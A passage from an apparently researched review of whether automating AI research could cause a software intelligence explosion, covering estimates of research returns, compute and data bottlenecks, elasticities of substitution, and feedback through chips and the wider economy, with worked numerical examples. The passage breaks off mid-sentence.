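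They then fitted a version of the Jones equation with random shocks to 255 measurements of the program's efficiency. This gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an r of about 0.83, roughly a third of the first estimate. The shortcut failed because Stockfish was not on a steady path. With an r of 0.83 and testing growing by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 19% a year, but it was growing almost three times as fast. Some of that progress would have happened even if the amount of testing had stayed constant, but dividing the two growth rates attributes all of it to the growth in testing.

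The chess estimate is below 1, but its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. In other fields Erdil and colleagues had much less data, usually a single figure for how fast efficiency had improved over a decade or two. They combined each figure with a very broad initial assumption about r, and measured research effort by the number of people who had written papers in the field.

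| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r from dividing growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

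All four central estimates are above 1, but they give only limited support for acceleration. The initial assumption was centred on 1, and every central estimate lies between 1 and the result of the shortcut, dividing the growth rates. With so little data, the more careful method mostly reproduces the shortcut's result, moved somewhat towards 1. In the only software field with enough data to check the shortcut, its result was almost three times too high. An error of that size in computer vision would put r at about 0.5, and the data cannot rule this out, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error there.

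The separate estimates of λ and β are weaker still. The central estimate of λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of the effect duplicated effort would have. Its 90% range runs from 0.29 to 6.02. If r is 1.44, the time the model takes to reach infinity is about 17 times the length of the first doubling when λ is 0.29, and about 4 times when λ is 1.41.

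The estimate of r also depends on how research input is measured. For a chess program, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower count usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input means a lower estimate of r. Researchers may also move into a field because it is progressing quickly, in which case the data would overstate or understate how much they contribute.

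Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, read the evidence more optimistically, arguing that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built on that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after full automation, at least at first. They based their estimate of r on the growth of research labour and software efficiency, then adjusted it for scarce computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time.

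Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024. Besiroglu is also an author of *Estimating Idea Production*, so the two groups' agreement is not independent confirmation. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

More recent data on language models have not narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves at leading laboratories. The lowest is a factor of 2.5 a year and covers only the first stage of training, while the highest is a factor of 10 and covers the whole process. Staff numbers at these laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year. Depending on which figures one chooses, the shortcut gives an r from about 0.8 to 3.3. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends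 on how one measures efficiency.

### Adding up the loops

The test r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A exceeds 1. This more general test also covers laboratories where people do some of the research.

In the fully automated Jones model, A affects dA/dt in two ways. Past discoveries affect new ones directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. Efficiency also increases AI labour, with an elasticity of 1 because L = C × A, and labour produces new discoveries with an elasticity of λ. Together, the two effects give the exponent p = 1 − β + λ.

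If β is positive, the same condition can be rearranged as

r × (percentage rise in research effort when A rises by 1%) > 1

Under full automation with fixed computing power, the second factor is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. If people still do much of the work, so that a 1% rise in efficiency adds only 0.4% to total research effort, r has to exceed 2.5, which is above the central estimate for every field in the table except solvers for logic problems. If better algorithms also made each AI researcher more able, so that the same 1% rise added 1.5% to effort, an r above 0.67 would be enough. Two people who accept the same estimate of r can therefore disagree about acceleration because they differ on how much AI contributes to research.

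Cunningham and colleagues split this second factor into the effect of efficiency on capability and the effect of capability on research effort. They regard the first as fairly well measured. There is almost no direct evidence on the second, so in their 2026 calibration they calculate how large that effect would have to be for progress to accelerate.

The equation L = C × A contains another simplification. A is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the computation needed to run one. A new training method could halve the computation needed to train a model without reducing the computation needed to run it. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and running efficiency as separate stocks, each of which can help improve the other.

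Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together if each speeds up the other. In an invented example, the loops within training efficiency add up to 0.8 and those within running efficiency to 0.7, which is 0.2 and 0.3 short of 1. Suppose also that a 1% rise in either kind of efficiency speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%. Growth accelerates here because the product of the cross-effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of the shortfalls (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). If each cross-effect were 0.2, their product would be 0.04 and growth would slow down.

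Cunningham and colleagues also show how a growth spurt could end. They consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose that each part initially uses half of the computation. A 1% improvement in the part that AI can improve then raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After that part has improved tenfold, the other part accounts for most of the computation, and a further 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however much AI improves its part.

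### What carries over from human research

Apart from the chess data, the estimates of r come from years in which people did almost all the research. Applying them to AI means assuming that adding AI researchers would have about the same effect as adding human ones.

The value of λ could be higher for AI researchers than for humans. Effort is duplicated when researchers work in parallel, but AI researchers could also work faster, and a researcher who works twice as fast can use the results of one project in the next. Davidson and Houlden consider a laboratory that replaces each person with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. If this counts as 900 times as many researchers, with λ = 0.5, progress speeds up by a factor of 30. If duplication applies only to the number of systems and the laboratory gets the full benefit of their speed, the factor is about 164. The second figure assumes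 that researchers never have to wait for experiments, which is unlikely when computing power is scarce.

Erdil and colleagues note that a new researcher may be less productive than the average one. If so, effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and estimates of r based on headcount are too low. Copies of one AI system would not have this problem.

Other evidence suggests that λ could be lower. Copies of one system may be likely to think of the same ideas, and an experiment that METR published in July 2026 found steeply diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues compared how much people and AI agents sped up the training of a small language model per dollar spent. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but had almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars. For people, each further 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500. The agents'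 result came from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence of what later systems could do, but it does show that modelers cannot simply use the human value of λ for agents.

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one quantity, called research effort, and assume that a given amount of it has the same effect whatever its source. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but they need it to apply the historical record to AI. They think it may be possible to avoid the assumption by directly measuring how much more research a laboratory does when it switches to a more capable model. One could then estimate the strength of the loop without understanding how AI researchers differ from people. Laboratories hold most of the data this would require but have published little of it.

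The historical estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments or methods that only work in larger training runs. The automated model holds computing power constant, so an r estimated from that period could be too high for it.

The shortcut for estimating r also depends on steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues defend using it on past data because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed progress up. It fails completely in the fully automated model, where AI labour is C × A and C is constant, so research effort grows at the same rate as efficiency. Dividing the two rates gives 1 whether the true r is 0.5 or 2, so a laboratory that automated its research and kept using the shortcut would conclude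 that its progress was exactly on the border between slowing down and speeding up.

Researchers can address this problem by checking whether the growth rate is rising or falling, and by fitting the whole equation instead of comparing two averages. Erdil and colleagues did this for chess, where they had hundreds of measurements and where testing and efficiency had not risen in step. Data on AI training are much scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues say that measuring r when growth isn't steady is a task for future work.

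Finally, the model includes growth in the amount of AI labour but not in how intelligent the AI is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests that this makes the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could put some of their effort into making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that led to faster progress. This is a good reason to think that leaving out intelligence doesn't make the model overestimate progress. Actual progress could still be slower than the model predicts, because the model also leaves out delays and assumes full automation.

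Davidson and Houlden respond to the same gap by adjusting r for smarter AI, but the historical record provides little basis for choosing the size of the adjustment. Economists can try to estimate the effect of adding researchers because the number of researchers in the data grows many times over. Researchers in the 2000s were not many times more intelligent than those in the 1930s, so the same data contain almost no information about the effect of greater intelligence.

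## Bottlenecks in compute, data and human labour

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a new machine does 90 of those hours' work in an instant. The other 10 hours remain, so the job runs 10 times faster, and no better machine for the first part can improve on that. More generally, if a share s of the job runs m times faster, the whole job runs

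1/((1 − s) + s/m)

times faster. With s = 0.9, a tenfold speed-up of the first part makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 9.2 times faster. The limit rises steeply as s approaches 1. It is 2 if a machine does half the job instantly, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

The automated version of Jones's model has no such limit, because research in it needs only AI labour and existing knowledge. In practice, researchers also need chips for experiments, data for training and, so far, people to decide what is worth trying. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had taken a third of the engineers' time, and they now did it eight times as fast, their whole job would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

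Amdahl's law treats the parts of a job as fixed, but a laboratory can change how much of each part it does. If code becomes almost free, researchers can write more of it to plan their experiments better, and so need fewer of them. Economists try to measure how far such substitution can go.

### Substitution between labour and compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Economists usually build σ into a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

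F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. F is the resulting research effort, which replaces L in the Jones equation. At σ = 1 the exponent 1/ρ is undefined, and the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose that compute stays fixed, both inputs start at 1 and γ is 0.5. The table gives research effort as labour grows.

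| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | 250,000 | No limit |

Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. ρ is then negative, so L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term. Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on the part that stays the same gives his limit of 10. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

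In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) used this formula to set out the case against his earlier work. Writers at Epoch AI had taken a σ of about 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, unlimited numbers of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about six times faster than now. Davidson had heard of economic estimates that imply maximum speed-ups of anywhere from 2 to 100 times. All of them come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied far less than it would in an automated laboratory, so they are a poor guide to what happens when labour grows a millionfold.

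A ceiling on effort also changes the condition for runaway growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for each case, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips is fixed. In the notation of the Jones model:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
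| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion.

Even the middle row requires a high r for an explosion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. In a competitive market that share equals γ, so an explosion would require r above 3. They express this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) by dividing every estimate of r by three, which brings all of their own estimates below 1.

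These conditions concern the long run, and a σ below 1 still leaves room for a large burst of progress. Suppose σ is 0.71 again, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, which gives an unusually high r of 5, and AI labour grows in step with efficiency. Compute prevents A from reaching infinity in this case, but the growth rate of A still rises at first, peaking at about 1.6 times its starting value when A has grown 32-fold. The growth rate then declines, but it does not fall below its starting value until A has grown about 3,700-fold.

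### Weak links

The CES function above has two inputs, but researchers do many different tasks, and AI may take them over one at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) models AI this way. In the model, a machine can completely replace a person within each task, but the tasks are complements. As *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

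Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, total output is capped by the scarcest task, even when the output of every other task is infinite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of transistors. Someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

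Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy on this principle and used it to project growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These figures are preliminary and depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when.

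An AI laboratory should have fewer weak links than an economy, since almost all of its work happens on computers. People and compute limit its progress in different ways. If human judgement is the weak link, the limit disappears once AI systems can judge as well as people. Amdahl's formula implies that the last few per cent of automation would then bring most of the gain, so progress could look modest for years before a sudden jump. If compute is the weak link, the limit remains even as AI improves, because better AI can only get more out of each chip, not increase the number of chips.

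### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the mix of researchers and compute that made its research cheapest. This let them estimate σ from how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

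They estimated σ in two ways. With labour and compute as the inputs to research, as in the formula above, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two strong substitutes. With labour and *frontier experiments* as the inputs, meaning experiments about as large as the training runs for the company's best models, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

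The estimates diverge because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier experiments became more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. Over the same years, however, frontier models grew enormously. If compute halves in price while a frontier experiment needs four times as much of it, the experiment costs twice as much. Measured by the price of an experiment, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive relative to labour, which buyers do only when they have no good replacement for it.

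Both estimates have serious weaknesses. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They calculate the number of frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so it never changes in their data. The second estimate therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers varied, and they warn that it could be badly wrong.

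The first estimate of σ uses better data, but it is fragile too. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, yet in its own model an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. The first method also seems to leave something out. Adding the size of frontier models to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if their size made no difference to research.

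Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The study is most useful for showing that the disagreement over σ is about how large experiments need to be. People have reason to expect a high σ if they think researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and a low one if they think researchers must keep testing ideas near full size.

### How large experiments have to be

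A commenter on Davidson's post argued from history against a low σ, which would make compute and labour strong complements. By the commenter's account, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude over the 13 years to 2025, and the human labour devoted to frontier research by only three or four. With a low σ, such uneven growth would have left laboratories with far more compute than their staff could use. The share of their budgets spent on compute would also have shrunk as compute got cheaper, but it did not. Davidson accepted this as an objection to a model in which raw compute is the input, but pointed out that it is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed little.

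The commenter's other argument applies to both versions. A company with OpenAI's chips, but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee, would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the human level. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the version with frontier experiments, but not a decisive one. Researchers at real laboratories say they want more compute, while the aliens might not, because they could not keep up with the chips they had. This is evidence that real laboratories are already near the point where experiments become scarce.

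Whitfill and Wu note that better researchers could also get more from the same compute by choosing more promising ideas, designing experiments more carefully, or testing ideas at small scale first. Their formula for the number of frontier experiments includes a multiplier, x, for what a laboratory gains by extrapolating from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-sized result, x is 1,000.

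They hold x constant, and the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency let researchers halve the size of their experiments. The number of useful experiments would then double along with the number of AI researchers, and the condition for an explosion would return to r > 1 for any value of σ. Experiments could not keep shrinking forever, though. Davidson thinks researchers might learn nothing from an experiment that uses a billionth of the compute of a frontier training run.

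Eth and Davidson argue in their paper for Forethought that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could support more and more of them. This is right if researchers want to repeat experiments of a fixed capability. But a laboratory also uses better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain then benefits the experiments and the frontier model equally, so the laboratory can run only as many frontier-size experiments as before.

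AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, each additional system leaves slightly less compute for testing what the others propose. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more theory and more statistical analysis of past data will not settle these questions, and that researchers should run experiments on research itself. They could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements each team finds. They could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would come close to measuring x. Very few organisations could carry out the second test, because it requires a frontier-sized training run. Cunningham and colleagues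 suggest a cheaper first step, which is to ask managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who choose between researchers and compute every time they set a budget.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Compute may limit the benefits of an algorithm as well as the search for it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much compute each one saved.

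The savings were far too small to explain the total. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute, and together they made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so some of the improvements evidently overlapped. Including published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, still left the combined gain below 100 times.

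Gundlach and colleagues accounted for most of the missing progress by looking at larger amounts of compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder level, which takes more compute. They extended this trend to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. They also included a second change that matters more at larger scales, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of data. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

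That total depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a frontier model has, and nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs for large training runs as people have with Transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain. Still, the small-scale measurements need no extrapolation, and they are enough to show that an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale.

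This makes the growth rate of the variable A depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a series of ever larger models all use the same recent design, which is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Their efficiency does not grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, but it grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything new. Anyone who estimates r from the 63% figure therefore counts progress that came from buying more chips as progress from research.

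In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what this could mean for self-improvement. The usual assumption is C = A × T, where C now stands for capability and T for training compute. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that T is 100 and A is 50, so that C is 5,000. If AI researchers double A to 100, C doubles to 10,000. If they then raise A to 1,000, C remains 10,000, because the laboratory doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. Under the usual assumption it would have been 100,000. Once the laboratory has ten times as much compute, C jumps to a million. In this model, automating research on a fixed stock of chips produces a short burst of progress and then nothing until more chips arrive.

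Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation of the evidence, based on what economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing and they were looking for such algorithms. They had little reason to search for methods that would need far more compute than anyone owned, and no way to test them. By the same logic, researchers whose compute stopped growing would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academics with few chips already do to some extent.

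Past data on frontier models fit both explanations, because compute grew throughout the period. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which gives the second explanation some support. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and people found large savings at that scale once they looked for them. It is unknown whether they could have found as many without learning from much larger models.

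Gundlach and colleagues' results also matter for how large experiments should be. If the most valuable inventions look unimpressive in small tests, a laboratory that relies on such tests will discard some of them. An AI researcher would have to predict which inventions improve with scale, with few past examples to learn from.

### Data

A shortage of data would weaken a different part of the loop, the training of new models. A laboratory could have excellent algorithms and plenty of chips and still be unable to produce a more capable model. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who concluded that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

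If Millidge is right, the room for further progress depends on the kind of data. A laboratory can gain only once from removing bad text from a training set. Gundlach and colleagues cite measurements that suggest this gain is moderate. Most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though a tenfold improvement has been claimed for one newer collection. Laboratories can, however, keep producing data for the later stages of training, such as practice problems with answers that a program can check. Ho and Whitfill note that AI systems could help by writing more varied problems and verifying solutions, so a software explosion remains conceivable even if most progress comes from data.

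This works best where results can be checked quickly. A program can test whether code runs faster, but there is no quick way to test whether a research direction will look wise in two years. Another commenter on Davidson's post argued that AI systems would have to learn to judge research directions through experience at the frontier of research, and that this judgement goes out of date as the frontier moves. Davidson replied that AI systems can pool what they learn. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might take part in ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000. However, the laboratory still has to run those experiments, so compute again limits this kind of data.

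### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe arise when AI can improve only one of two algorithms that training needs. The compute needed for the two adds up, so overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where AI can improve A₂ but not A₁. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of hours.

Suppose, for example, that the second algorithm uses 90% of the compute at first, so overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold, and that A₂ initially grows at 50% a year. A₂'s growth rate rises in proportion to overall efficiency, because more efficient AI does more research. But it falls by 13% with each doubling of A₂, because ideas get harder to find. The table shows both efficiencies relative to their starting values.

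| Year | A₂ | Growth rate of A₂ | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 45% |
| 2.1 | 6 | 140% | 4 | 84% |
| 3.1 | 30 | 195% | 7.7 | 45% |
| 3.7 | 100 | 183% | 9.2 | 15% |

Overall growth almost doubles in the first two years and then falls to a third of its starting rate within another year and a half. If AI could improve both algorithms equally well under the same rule, efficiency would become infinite after 2.5 years. At the peak, an observer could not tell from the record of overall efficiency which of these two futures is coming. The record of A₂ would be misleading, since its growth continues to accelerate for about a year after overall growth has begun to slow. The observer would need to know the share of compute that goes to the part AI cannot improve, which starts at 10%, reaches 40% at the peak and passes 90% by the last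 row.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. A laboratory could respond to the slowdown by moving its human researchers to the first algorithm, which becomes more valuable to improve as it comes to account for most of the cost. The spurt could turn into lasting acceleration if AI learned to do that work too. Otherwise, overall progress would eventually be only as fast as people could improve the first algorithm.

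## Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The limits in the previous section apply to a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, but real laboratories keep buying more. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If better AI helps design chips or pay for them, computing power becomes part of the feedback loop.

### Three loops and their speeds

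Better software lets existing chips do more work, and better chip designs let the same money buy more computation. AI can also earn money, which pays for more chips of any design.

| Loop | What it needs besides AI | When the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Chips for experiments | As soon as the laboratory puts the new software to work |
| Better chip designs | Factories that can make the new design | Gradually, as new chips replace old ones |
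| More chips bought with income | Customers, factories and electricity | After suppliers have expanded |

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, better software raises effective compute immediately, while better hardware raises it only as new chips are bought. For example, a laboratory might spend a constant sum on chips and lose 30% of its stock each year to wear or obsolescence, the rate Epoch AI cites. If its software became twice as efficient, its effective compute would double at once. If a new chip design doubled the computation that each dollar buys, the laboratory would have only 26% more compute after one year and 78% more after five.

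A single company can buy extra chips quickly, but the industry as a whole has to build factories, which take roughly two years from construction to production. *GATE* represents this with costs that rise faster than the number of chips. In one illustrative setting of its formula, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the list price, and adding three times the existing stock costs seven times the list price.

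### Sectors that speed one another up

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a model from their 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They treat the economy as an innovation network, a set of research sectors in which progress in one can speed up progress in the others. Each sector follows an equation like Jones's, so each has its own diminishing returns.

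An invented example with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose that AI does all the research in software and chip design, and that spending on chips is constant. The quantity of AI labour is then A × H, where A is algorithmic efficiency and H is the computation that a dollar buys. This ignores the time it takes to replace old chips. In both sectors λ is 0.4, while β is 0.5 in software and 1.1 in chips. The return to research, r, is therefore 0.8 in software and 0.36 in chips, so neither sector would accelerate alone. The equations give the following elasticities.

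| | Software 1% more efficient | Chips 1% more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the speed of software progress | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Change in the speed of chip progress | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Mathematicians call such a grid of numbers a matrix. To test whether the pair accelerates, one looks for gains in the two sectors that raise their speeds of progress in the same proportions. Here, those gains are 2% in software and 1% in chips. The speed of software progress then rises by 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2%, and the speed of chip progress by 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1%. Both increases are 1.1 times the gains that caused them, and this multiple is called an eigenvalue. The matrix has another eigenvalue, 0.1, but whether growth accelerates depends on the largest, which must be above 1. With only one sector, the matrix has a single entry, p, and the test becomes the familiar p > 1.

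The next table compares how fast the sectors grow when they help each other with how fast each grows when the other does not grow. Software starts out growing 55% a year and chips 25%.

| Year | Software, together | Chips, together | Software, alone | Chips, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 32% | 43% | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 45% | 35% | 9% |
| 15 | 169% | 77% | 30% | 7% |
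| 20 | 550% | 250% | 26% | 6% |

Together, the two become infinite after about 22 years. The acceleration is mild for most of that time. In the first five years, software's growth rate rises by less than a third.

When AI does all the research in both sectors and its labour is A × H, the largest eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when the two returns to research add up to more than 1. In the example they add up to 1.16. A forecaster who looked only at software and estimated r at 0.8 would have ruled out an acceleration that the two sectors produce together.

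### How much automation an explosion needs

These loops can matter even when AI does only part of the research. Davidson and colleagues assume that tasks combine in Cobb–Douglas form, the case σ = 1 from the previous section. Under this assumption, if AI does 20% of the tasks in a sector, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to the sector's total effort. Each loop's strength is therefore proportional to the share of tasks that AI does, so more automation can make up for steeper diminishing returns.

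They also add the production of ordinary goods and services, which pays for new chips. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on the share of tasks AI does in each sector, how strongly returns diminish there, and workers' share of national income. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13%.

Round numbers close to those in earlier sections reproduce this figure: an r of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.3 for research in the rest of the economy, with workers receiving 60% of income.

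| Where AI does tasks | Contribution if AI does all of them | Contribution if AI does 13.3% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.67 |
| Other research | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 0.13 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1 |

Growth explodes when the total is above 1. The first two contributions are the values of r. Other research contributes 0.3 divided by the workers' share of income. The division accounts for the additional ordinary machines and buildings that firms build when productivity rises. Production contributes 1 because, if machines and AI did all the work, doubling both would double output, which is just enough to double them again.

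Chip research contributes five times as much as production. The working paper also gives a ratio of about five, although a summary by the same researchers gives ten. With either ratio, the threshold depends heavily on r, which is set to 5 based on the history of transistor density. But the model needs r to be measured in terms of the amount of AI labour that a dollar's worth of chips can run. If r is only 2.5 by that measure, the threshold rises from 13% to 20%.

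Automation raises growth well before it reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would double the economy's long-run growth rate by doing 8% of tasks. Growth rises faster as automation increases because each gain leads to a further gain. If the feedback loops return half of each gain, the total is twice the original gain (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), and if they return nine tenths, the total is ten times the original.

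Just above the threshold, growth accelerates so slowly that output may take many decades to reach infinity. It accelerates much faster when software research is fully automated and there is a small amount of automation elsewhere. With the round numbers above, software research alone would bring the total to 1, so a little automation in chip research would push it above 1. In one illustrative calibration of this case, Davidson and his coauthors get a singularity within six years.

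The low threshold comes partly from the Cobb–Douglas assumption, which rules out the bottlenecks that arise when tasks are complements. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and they show that growth can still explode despite them if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The condition is then no longer a fixed percentage, because growth could slow down again if AI took over 13% of all tasks and stopped there.

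### Income in the laboratory's own loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a model with one kind of research. They write the eigenvalue condition as a sum of three terms, and progress accelerates on its own if the sum exceeds 1. The first term is the core loop between algorithmic efficiency and capability from earlier sections. The second covers income that buys training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third covers income that buys chips to run experiments and AI researchers.

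In an invented example, suppose that a 1% rise in each of the following has these effects:

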